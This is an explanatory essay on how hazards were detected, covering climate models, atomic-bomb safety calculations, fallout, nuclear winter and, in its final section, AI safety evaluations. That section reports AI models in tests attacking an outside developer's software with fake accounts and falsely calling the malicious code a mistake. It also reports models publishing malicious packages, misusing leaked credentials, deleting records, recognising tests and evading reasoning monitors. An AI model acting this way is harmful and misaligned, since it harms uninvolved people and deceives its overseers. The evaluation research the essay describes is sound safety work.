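Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, so the two mistakes partly cancelled. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but 0.41 after correction for the forcing error. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, is therefore about right to say that the models were correct for "mostly the right reasons". The models also predicted warming when most people thought the world was cooling.

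### ExxonMobil's projections

The oil company Exxon had its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these, from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 testable projections in total. The company's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, mostly with university colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

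Using the same methods as Hausfather's team, Supran and colleagues found that 10 of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, matched later temperatures. When they counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 matched, or 83 percent. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. The earliest projection, from 1977, was far too warm. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

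In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits over such statements, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the written projections. The projections show only that Exxon knew what university scientists knew. It knew this because it had hired people who could do the same work.

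### What the models left open

In 1979 the Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Computers had become millions of times faster in those 42 years, but clouds are still too small for global models to simulate directly. The range narrowed largely because researchers combined models with temperature records and evidence from past climates.

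Regional forecasts are less reliable than global ones, as Charney's group had warned. In most models, for example, the eastern tropical Pacific warms at least as fast as the west, but in reality it barely warmed for several decades after 1980. This matters because temperatures there affect rainfall in much of the world.

Models are also a poor guide to tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going. The *Global Tipping Points Report* of October 2025 concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, at about 1.2°C of warming. Scientists disagree about whether the Atlantic current that carries heat north towards Europe could shut down. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) found that the current weakened but survived in 34 models, even under extreme conditions. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) found that it eventually shut down in high-emission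 simulations that continued past 2100.

The heat since 2023 surprised the modellers. Gavin Schmidt of NASA, who had worked on the Hausfather study, wrote in 2024 that 2023 had been about 0.2°C warmer than expected. The year 2024 was hotter still, at about 1.55°C above the average for 1850–1900, according to the WMO. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, explains part of this. Helge Goessling and colleagues showed that the Earth had also reflected unusually little sunlight in 2023, mostly because there was less low cloud.

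Nobody is sure why cloud cover declined. Hansen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the decline to a 2020 rule that cut sulphur in ships' fuel, since sulphate particles brighten clouds. Other estimates of the rule's warming effect are only a few hundredths of a degree. If warming itself is thinning the clouds, the climate is more sensitive than most scientists think. Better measurements of the particles would help, but Glory, the NASA satellite built to take them, crashed on launch in 2011, and the next satellite with similar instruments did not fly until 2024.

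### AI models of weather and climate

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model uses decades of past weather data to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It beats the physics-based model on many measures and uses far less computing power.

Global warming is a harder problem for such models because the future climate is not in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a gap using hurricanes. They trained an AI weather model on data without any strong tropical cyclones, then gave it the conditions before a storm of the highest category. The model forecast a much weaker storm. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model did better because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

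Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, combines the two approaches by calculating large-scale winds from physics and using a neural network for small-scale processes such as clouds. Its developers reported that it did not extend to climates very different from today's. Manabe and Wetherald could calculate a climate that nobody had seen because their equations did not depend on past weather. Researchers can also train AI on the output of physics models of a warmer world. They can then run thousands of simulations with little computing power to look for rare floods or heatwaves, but the AI reproduces any errors the physics models make about clouds.

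### Committed before the harm was visible

Scientists detected this hazard before it had done much visible harm, but that did not necessarily leave plenty of time. Charney's group thought the deep oceans could delay the warming by decades, so people might get no warning until a large change was inevitable.

By the group's own figures, carbon dioxide had already risen from about 290 to 334 parts per million, a fifth of a doubling. At 3°C per doubling, that meant about 0.6°C of eventual warming even if the level never rose again. Holding the level there would have required people to cut emissions by roughly half at once, because about half of what they emitted stayed in the air.

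Later work found that if emissions stopped completely, the oceans would go on absorbing carbon dioxide, which would roughly cancel the delayed warming. In 2020 Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared models of such a stop and found that after 50 years the temperature had changed, on average, by less than 0.1°C, so past warming was not reversed. The sea would also keep rising for centuries. Children's blood lead levels fell within a few years of the switch to cleaner petrol, but ending carbon dioxide emissions would only prevent further warming.

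The world cannot quickly stop all carbon dioxide emissions, because a coal power station typically runs for about 40 years, and steelworks, gas boilers and lorries also last a long time. Dan Tong and colleagues calculated in 2019 that existing power stations, factories, buildings and vehicles would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lives, equal to 18 years of global fossil fuel emissions at the rate of the time. Most of that equipment was built after the Charney report, and about two-thirds of all carbon emissions from fossil fuels have also come since then.

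## Nuclear weapons, fallout and nuclear winter

People burned coal for more than a century while scientists worked out what it was doing to the climate. But the physicists who built the atomic bomb had to judge before the first explosion whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Wildavsky's trial and error is no use against a hazard like that, because the error would kill everyone who might learn from it, so the physicists had to rely on calculation.

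### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. At very high temperatures atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which can release energy, as it does in the Sun. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, they might heat the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, and the reaction could spread round the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage in which he called such a reaction "the ultimate catastrophe". Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, went over the idea with others and concluded that the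 reaction would not happen. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces an interview in which he later told the story.

The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, LA-602. It may not follow the wartime calculations exactly, but the reasoning was probably much the same:

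1. A bomb heats a ball of air so much that nitrogen nuclei in it fuse and release energy.
2. The hot electrons in the air give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.
3. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, for example that nuclei react every time they touch. Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose and was only about 1.6 at its lowest. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius to bring the factor that low, and none of the planned bombs could. In a larger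 ball, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

The three wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, did that work and ruled out a spreading explosion in either the air or the oceans.

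### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers of this test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the bomb released 15 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, would be inert. Exactly how they made this mistake was still secret 60 years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

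Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that radioactive dust, or fallout, spread over 7,000 square miles. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but those on Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, waited two days while the dust fell. A Japanese fishing boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep out spies rather than to protect health. Its 23 crewmen received about 290 roentgens of radiation, when the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff at most 3.9. One of the crewmen died that September. The bomb went off at ground level and would have thrown up a great deal of radioactive coral even at 6 megatons, so the lithium was only partly to blame.

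In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen compares the two calculations and is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and not the nitrogen. Luck was only part of the reason. In 1946 they were checking whether a catastrophe was possible, so they exaggerated every danger. Before Bravo they were making a best estimate of the size of an explosion, and they left out a reaction they thought unimportant.

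But Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by as much, the error would have exceeded its narrowest safety factor. The atmosphere still would not have ignited, because that safety factor applied only at temperatures no bomb could produce.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to take such errors into account. When scientists calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they really give its chance if their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

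P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The second term is the risk that remains because the argument may be mistaken.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. Catastrophe would still be unlikely if it were flawed, so the reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

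A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make errors in 1 to 2 percent of drug doses, even though lives depend on correct calculations. A mistake can also lie in the underlying theory or in the model, meaning the choice of what to include. The predictions for Castle Bravo failed because of the model. Physicists understood nuclear reactions in general but had left out one that mattered. The ozone models of the early 1980s made the same kind of mistake by omitting reactions on polar clouds.

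When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, but hardly any lower. With ordinary risks, a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments fail. This is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that no argument could ever be good enough, since any argument may be flawed. Physicists used several arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. Black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and natural ones would then have been stopped inside the Earth long ago. Even if both points were wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that dangerous black holes could not form easily.

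The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because the experts would then be wrong in some unknown way. In 1959 Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, staying below that limit required the chance of disaster given a flaw to be less than 3 in 1,000. It quite possibly was, since the physicists had exaggerated the dangers and only a large mistake would have mattered. But nobody could calculate that chance, and the people who took the risk on everyone's behalf did so in secret.

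### Strontium in children's teeth

Secrecy also limited what people could learn about fallout. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air, but it was an internal Los Alamos report and gave no warning to anyone outside. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission began measuring fallout in the bones of dead people around the world, but the public did not learn of the project until 1956.

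The most worrying substance was strontium-90. Half of it decays in about 29 years, and the body treats it much like calcium. It fell on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk, so it entered their growing bones and teeth. Doctors already knew that radioactive material in bone could cause cancer, because they had seen this in women who painted watch dials with radium. But they did not know how much strontium-90 was reaching children. A similar question had arisen about lead in 1923, but tiny amounts of radioactive material are far easier to measure than tiny amounts of lead.

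According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* in 1958 that scientists collect milk teeth, which children lose anyway, so nobody would have to wait for deaths. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, took up the idea that year. In its booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, the committee urged people to send teeth at once because the teeth children were then losing, which had formed in the first years of testing, could never be replaced as evidence.

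A tooth gives a fairly good date for the exposure. By Rosenthal's figures, 32 percent of the crown of a milk incisor forms before birth and 68 percent after it, so

strontium in the incisor = 0.32 × level before birth + 0.68 × level after birth

with each amount measured per gram of calcium. For a second milk molar, the shares are 5 and 95 percent. Researchers could therefore compare different kinds of teeth to separate what a baby got from its mother's blood from what it got from food.

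They also had to show that strontium levels in teeth reflected those in bones. Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, reported in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961) that teeth and bones growing under the same conditions took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio. She had results from 20,439 teeth. According to *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later work suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. Reiss's husband, the physician Eric Reiss, presented the survey's results to the US Senate in support of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

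The treaty provided a kind of experiment. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) describes how strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose while testing continued and then fell sharply. These measurements were evidence of exposure. The survey did not follow the children to see who became ill, according to *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health. The teeth alone therefore cannot show how many cancers the tests caused.

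Washington University later found about 100,000 of the teeth in storage, unused. Researchers recruited 5,361 of the original donors for *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, which studied a different hazard, a local creek polluted by nuclear waste. Switzerland has also measured strontium in milk teeth, from children born as early as 1950. According to *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, budget cuts left a gap for the birth years 1972 to 1980, and the programme restarted after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

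Fallout partly supports the optimists, because nuclear physics supplied the instruments that detected it. But the weapons programme used those instruments first and kept many of its findings secret. Independent scientists had to collect their own evidence, much of it from children.

### Smoke over burning cities

The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed that a nuclear weapon could burn down a city, but until 1982 no one had worked out what the smoke from many such fires might do to the climate. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war. It considered dust and damage to the ozone layer but did not consider smoke.

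In 1982 Crutzen, who had earlier warned that aircraft could damage the ozone layer, was writing an article on nuclear war with the chemist John Birks. They first considered the effects on ozone, then realised that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight. In 1983 Sagan, Pollack and three colleagues calculated the cooling that would follow, which they called nuclear winter, using methods developed from their work on Martian dust.

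Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot is black, so sunlight warms it and the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot up. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, it can stay there for years.

Researchers often compare a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot that high with one between the United States and Russia that puts up 150 million. Spread evenly over the Earth, these come to about 0.01 and 0.3 grams per square metre. Suppose that each gram can absorb the light falling on about 5 square metres. With *m* grams overhead, the share of sunlight that the soot blocks is then

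1 − e^(−5m)

By this calculation, soot from the smaller war blocks about 5 percent of the light, and soot from the larger war blocks nearly 80 percent. The larger war produces thirty times as much soot, which blocks only about 16 times as much light because the particles shade one another.

Soot also heats the stratosphere and speeds up ozone destruction. In 2021 Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated a peak global ozone loss of about 25 percent for the smaller war and 75 percent for the larger. After the larger war, smoke would shield people from ultraviolet light at first, and exposure would be worst as the smoke cleared. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses these simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Hunger would probably kill far more people. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues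 estimated that more than 5 billion could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming countries stopped trading food.

### The dispute over severity

In the 1980s, Teller argued that there was too much uncertainty to know whether nuclear war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might, and he called Sagan a "propagandizer", as Ross (2025) recalls in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Larger studies soon moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing but still predicted that a major war would be catastrophic. Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when some of the same scientists began to model smaller wars.

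Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. University scientists replied that the simulation was based on a suburb with far too little to burn. A Livermore study in 2020 also found that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel.

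Oil-well and forest fires have given both sides some support, though neither is the same as a burning modern city. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed low, and he later admitted the mistake. But in 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires entered the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months, as the theory predicts.

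Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted them. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. He accepts that the scientists who found severe effects were not politically neutral either. Possible bias on both sides is a good reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

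Congress asked for such a check in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. It criticises some earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, more than now exist, or for assuming that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. At the launch, the committee advised people to look at the range of possible outcomes rather than the extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

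The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much any of its four war scenarios would cool the Earth. Fallout was outside its remit. It found the physical uncertainty especially large for the fires and their smoke. Researchers know little about what in modern cities would burn, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain. These uncertainties also multiply. If the amount of fuel, the soot from each tonne of it and the share that reaches the stratosphere could each be anywhere from half to double the best estimate, the total soot reaching the stratosphere could be anywhere from an eighth of the best estimate to eight times as much.

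Nobody can test nuclear winter directly, so the National Academies want several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do, and to measure the smoke from more real fires. A United Nations panel, the first to study the subject since 1988, is due to report in 2027. It was still updating the evidence in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

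## Misbehaviour of AI models found in safety tests

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb could calculate its effect on nitrogen, but nobody can predict a large AI model's behaviour by calculation. Developers do not write that behaviour line by line. They train the model on huge amounts of text and practice tasks, then have to try it out to see what it does. Most of what people know about dangerous behaviour in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, therefore comes from *evaluations*, structured tests that developers and outside groups often run before release.

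### How testers look for danger

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. A success is solid evidence, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Once the best models pass a test, it can no longer measure the full extent of their abilities. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network yet built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation.

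UK AISI points out that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is much harder than finding out whether it can. A model that can break into a network, for example, may never try to. Testers often put the model in a simulated workplace and watch what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four frontier models the job of coding assistant at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in the research. UK AISI later added a test that starts from a record of sabotage already under way, to see whether the model continues it.

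A test in a simulated workplace can show that a model will do something harmful in one situation. Finding no harm is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the test covers only the situations that the testers thought of and can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a test of 300 tasks has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.999^300) of catching it.

Writing many scenarios by hand is slow, so testers also use AI models to audit other models. In Petri, a tool Anthropic published in 2025, one model makes up the situation and plays the people and computers the tested model deals with. A model then grades the transcript. Testers can run hundreds of scenarios without endangering anyone, but the grader can make mistakes, and the tested model may notice that the situation is made up.

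Researchers also study the numbers inside a model while it works, a field called interpretability. One of Anthropic's tools turns this internal activity into a paragraph of plain language, which might show that a model suspects something it has not written down. But the paragraph can contain invented details. Anthropic puts more trust in a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and in its answers to questions, although a model may leave things out of both.

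Anthropic used a mixture of these methods on Claude Mythos 5, which it deployed in June 2026. In the system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, but reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

### The incident of July 2026

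A month later, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking. The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside the network. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. It left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 could not get in by the permitted routes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model then concluded that the target took software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used fake accounts to press for approval. This is a supply-chain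 attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

An outside programmer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. It kept trying until the run reached its length limit. The developer never approved the change.

AISI's security staff discovered the attack on 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They were monitoring AISI's systems in general, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself. They stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 overstepped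 in nine of its 43 runs.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided by alert people rather than by a technical barrier. It also accepts some blame. Some instructions wrongly barred agents from the network they needed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable.

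Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It rated the case about as serious as an earlier one involving the same model, which it had analysed in September. The instructions for that earlier evaluation said there was no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of the machines leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's database. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

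Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The evidence was on file for months before anyone recognised it, as with the satellite readings of the ozone hole.

### Replaying the attack

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it had simply made a mistake.

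An agent cannot keep the whole history of a long task in view, so its software sometimes replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the websites' responses so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the developer and the rules. They ran the task 25 times with no additions, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

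After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

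Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they also said that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. If the model had merely been careless, it should sometimes have argued wrongly that the developer was real, but the researchers saw no clear example of that. They conclude that this was probably a form of motivated reasoning, in which the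 goal of finishing the task shaped how the model interpreted the evidence. They suspect that training had rewarded such conclusions, but they lacked the information about its training to check.

Anthropic's study of the PyPI attack supports the same conclusion. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic also tried reminding the model of the rules. The model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

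To see whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI used Petri to build 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
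| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but this is not very reassuring, because difficulty was usually what stopped it. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, yet Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often in these exercises. The true gap may be smaller, since Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked later. Anthropic admits that its audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution.

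OpenAI, Meta and Google models also attacked or broke into real systems in incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026. That summer is therefore a reasonable date for when people detected the hazard that AI agents may harm outsiders to finish a task. Such agents had begun to spread widely about a year and a half earlier.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas chlorine destroys ozone in the same way whether or not a chemist is measuring it. This can distort test results in either direction. The model may behave worse than it would in reality if it identifies its surroundings as simulated, because its actions would then appear to harm nobody, or better if it identifies the situation as a test of its conduct.

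In 89 percent of AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it received were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32 percent may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the instructions did not permit the attacks in the simulation either.

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, and has some evidence for this because additional training of this kind reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI says it cannot separate the effect of better training from the effect of better test recognition.

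A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, then

observed rate = r × (1 − q)

Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If it recognised none of the runs as tests, and each run counts as a separate trial, its true rate of attempts is probably below 1 percent, since a higher rate would produce at least one attempt more than 95 percent of the time. If it recognised 90 percent of them, only the other 30 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10 percent. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these limits suggest, because the 300 runs used each of 100 scenarios three times.

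System cards from 2026 report that several models showed signs of suspecting they were being tested. The Mythos 5 card reported significant rates of reasoning about tests and grading. Anthropic estimated that in about 29 percent of transcripts, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites this figure and argues that testing before release cannot be the main means of control. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

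Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. They therefore advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

Using real systems can make a test more convincing, but the open internet access in AISI's test put a stranger's project at risk. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions protect outsiders but may also make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested.

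### The case for studying frontier models

AI companies have long argued that safety researchers need the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human ability, and that researchers could hardly make progress on them without such systems. It added that some safety methods work only on large models. OpenAI said in *Our Approach to Alignment Research* (2022) that it would learn what works by trying to align highly capable systems, that is, to make them reliably act as people intend.

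AISI's results partly support this. The attack rate rose from 0 percent in GPT-5.5 to 7 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent in GPT-6 Astra. Tests of GPT-5.5 alone would have shown it investigating outsiders but never attempting a delivery, mostly because it met practical obstacles.

But some warning signs had already appeared in weaker models. Opus 4.8 sometimes attacked outsiders too, and the incident Anthropic found in August involved an early version of the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the incidents were more serious examples of kinds of misbehaviour it already knew about. Researchers might have learned a good deal from the weaker models if they had built the right exercises sooner.

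Critics can also reply that if people can study a dangerous property only in a model that has it, someone has to create the danger first. A mistake during testing can cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, as nearly happened in July. Better average behaviour does not remove this problem, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

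The companies' argument supports building and studying a model more than it supports deploying it. Anthropic made this distinction in 2022, when it kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it immediately. But Mythos 5 was already in use when AISI discovered the July attack. The argument also doesn't show how many companies need to build such models, or how quickly. Anthropic now supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier development so that safety research can keep up.

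### Who may see the evidence

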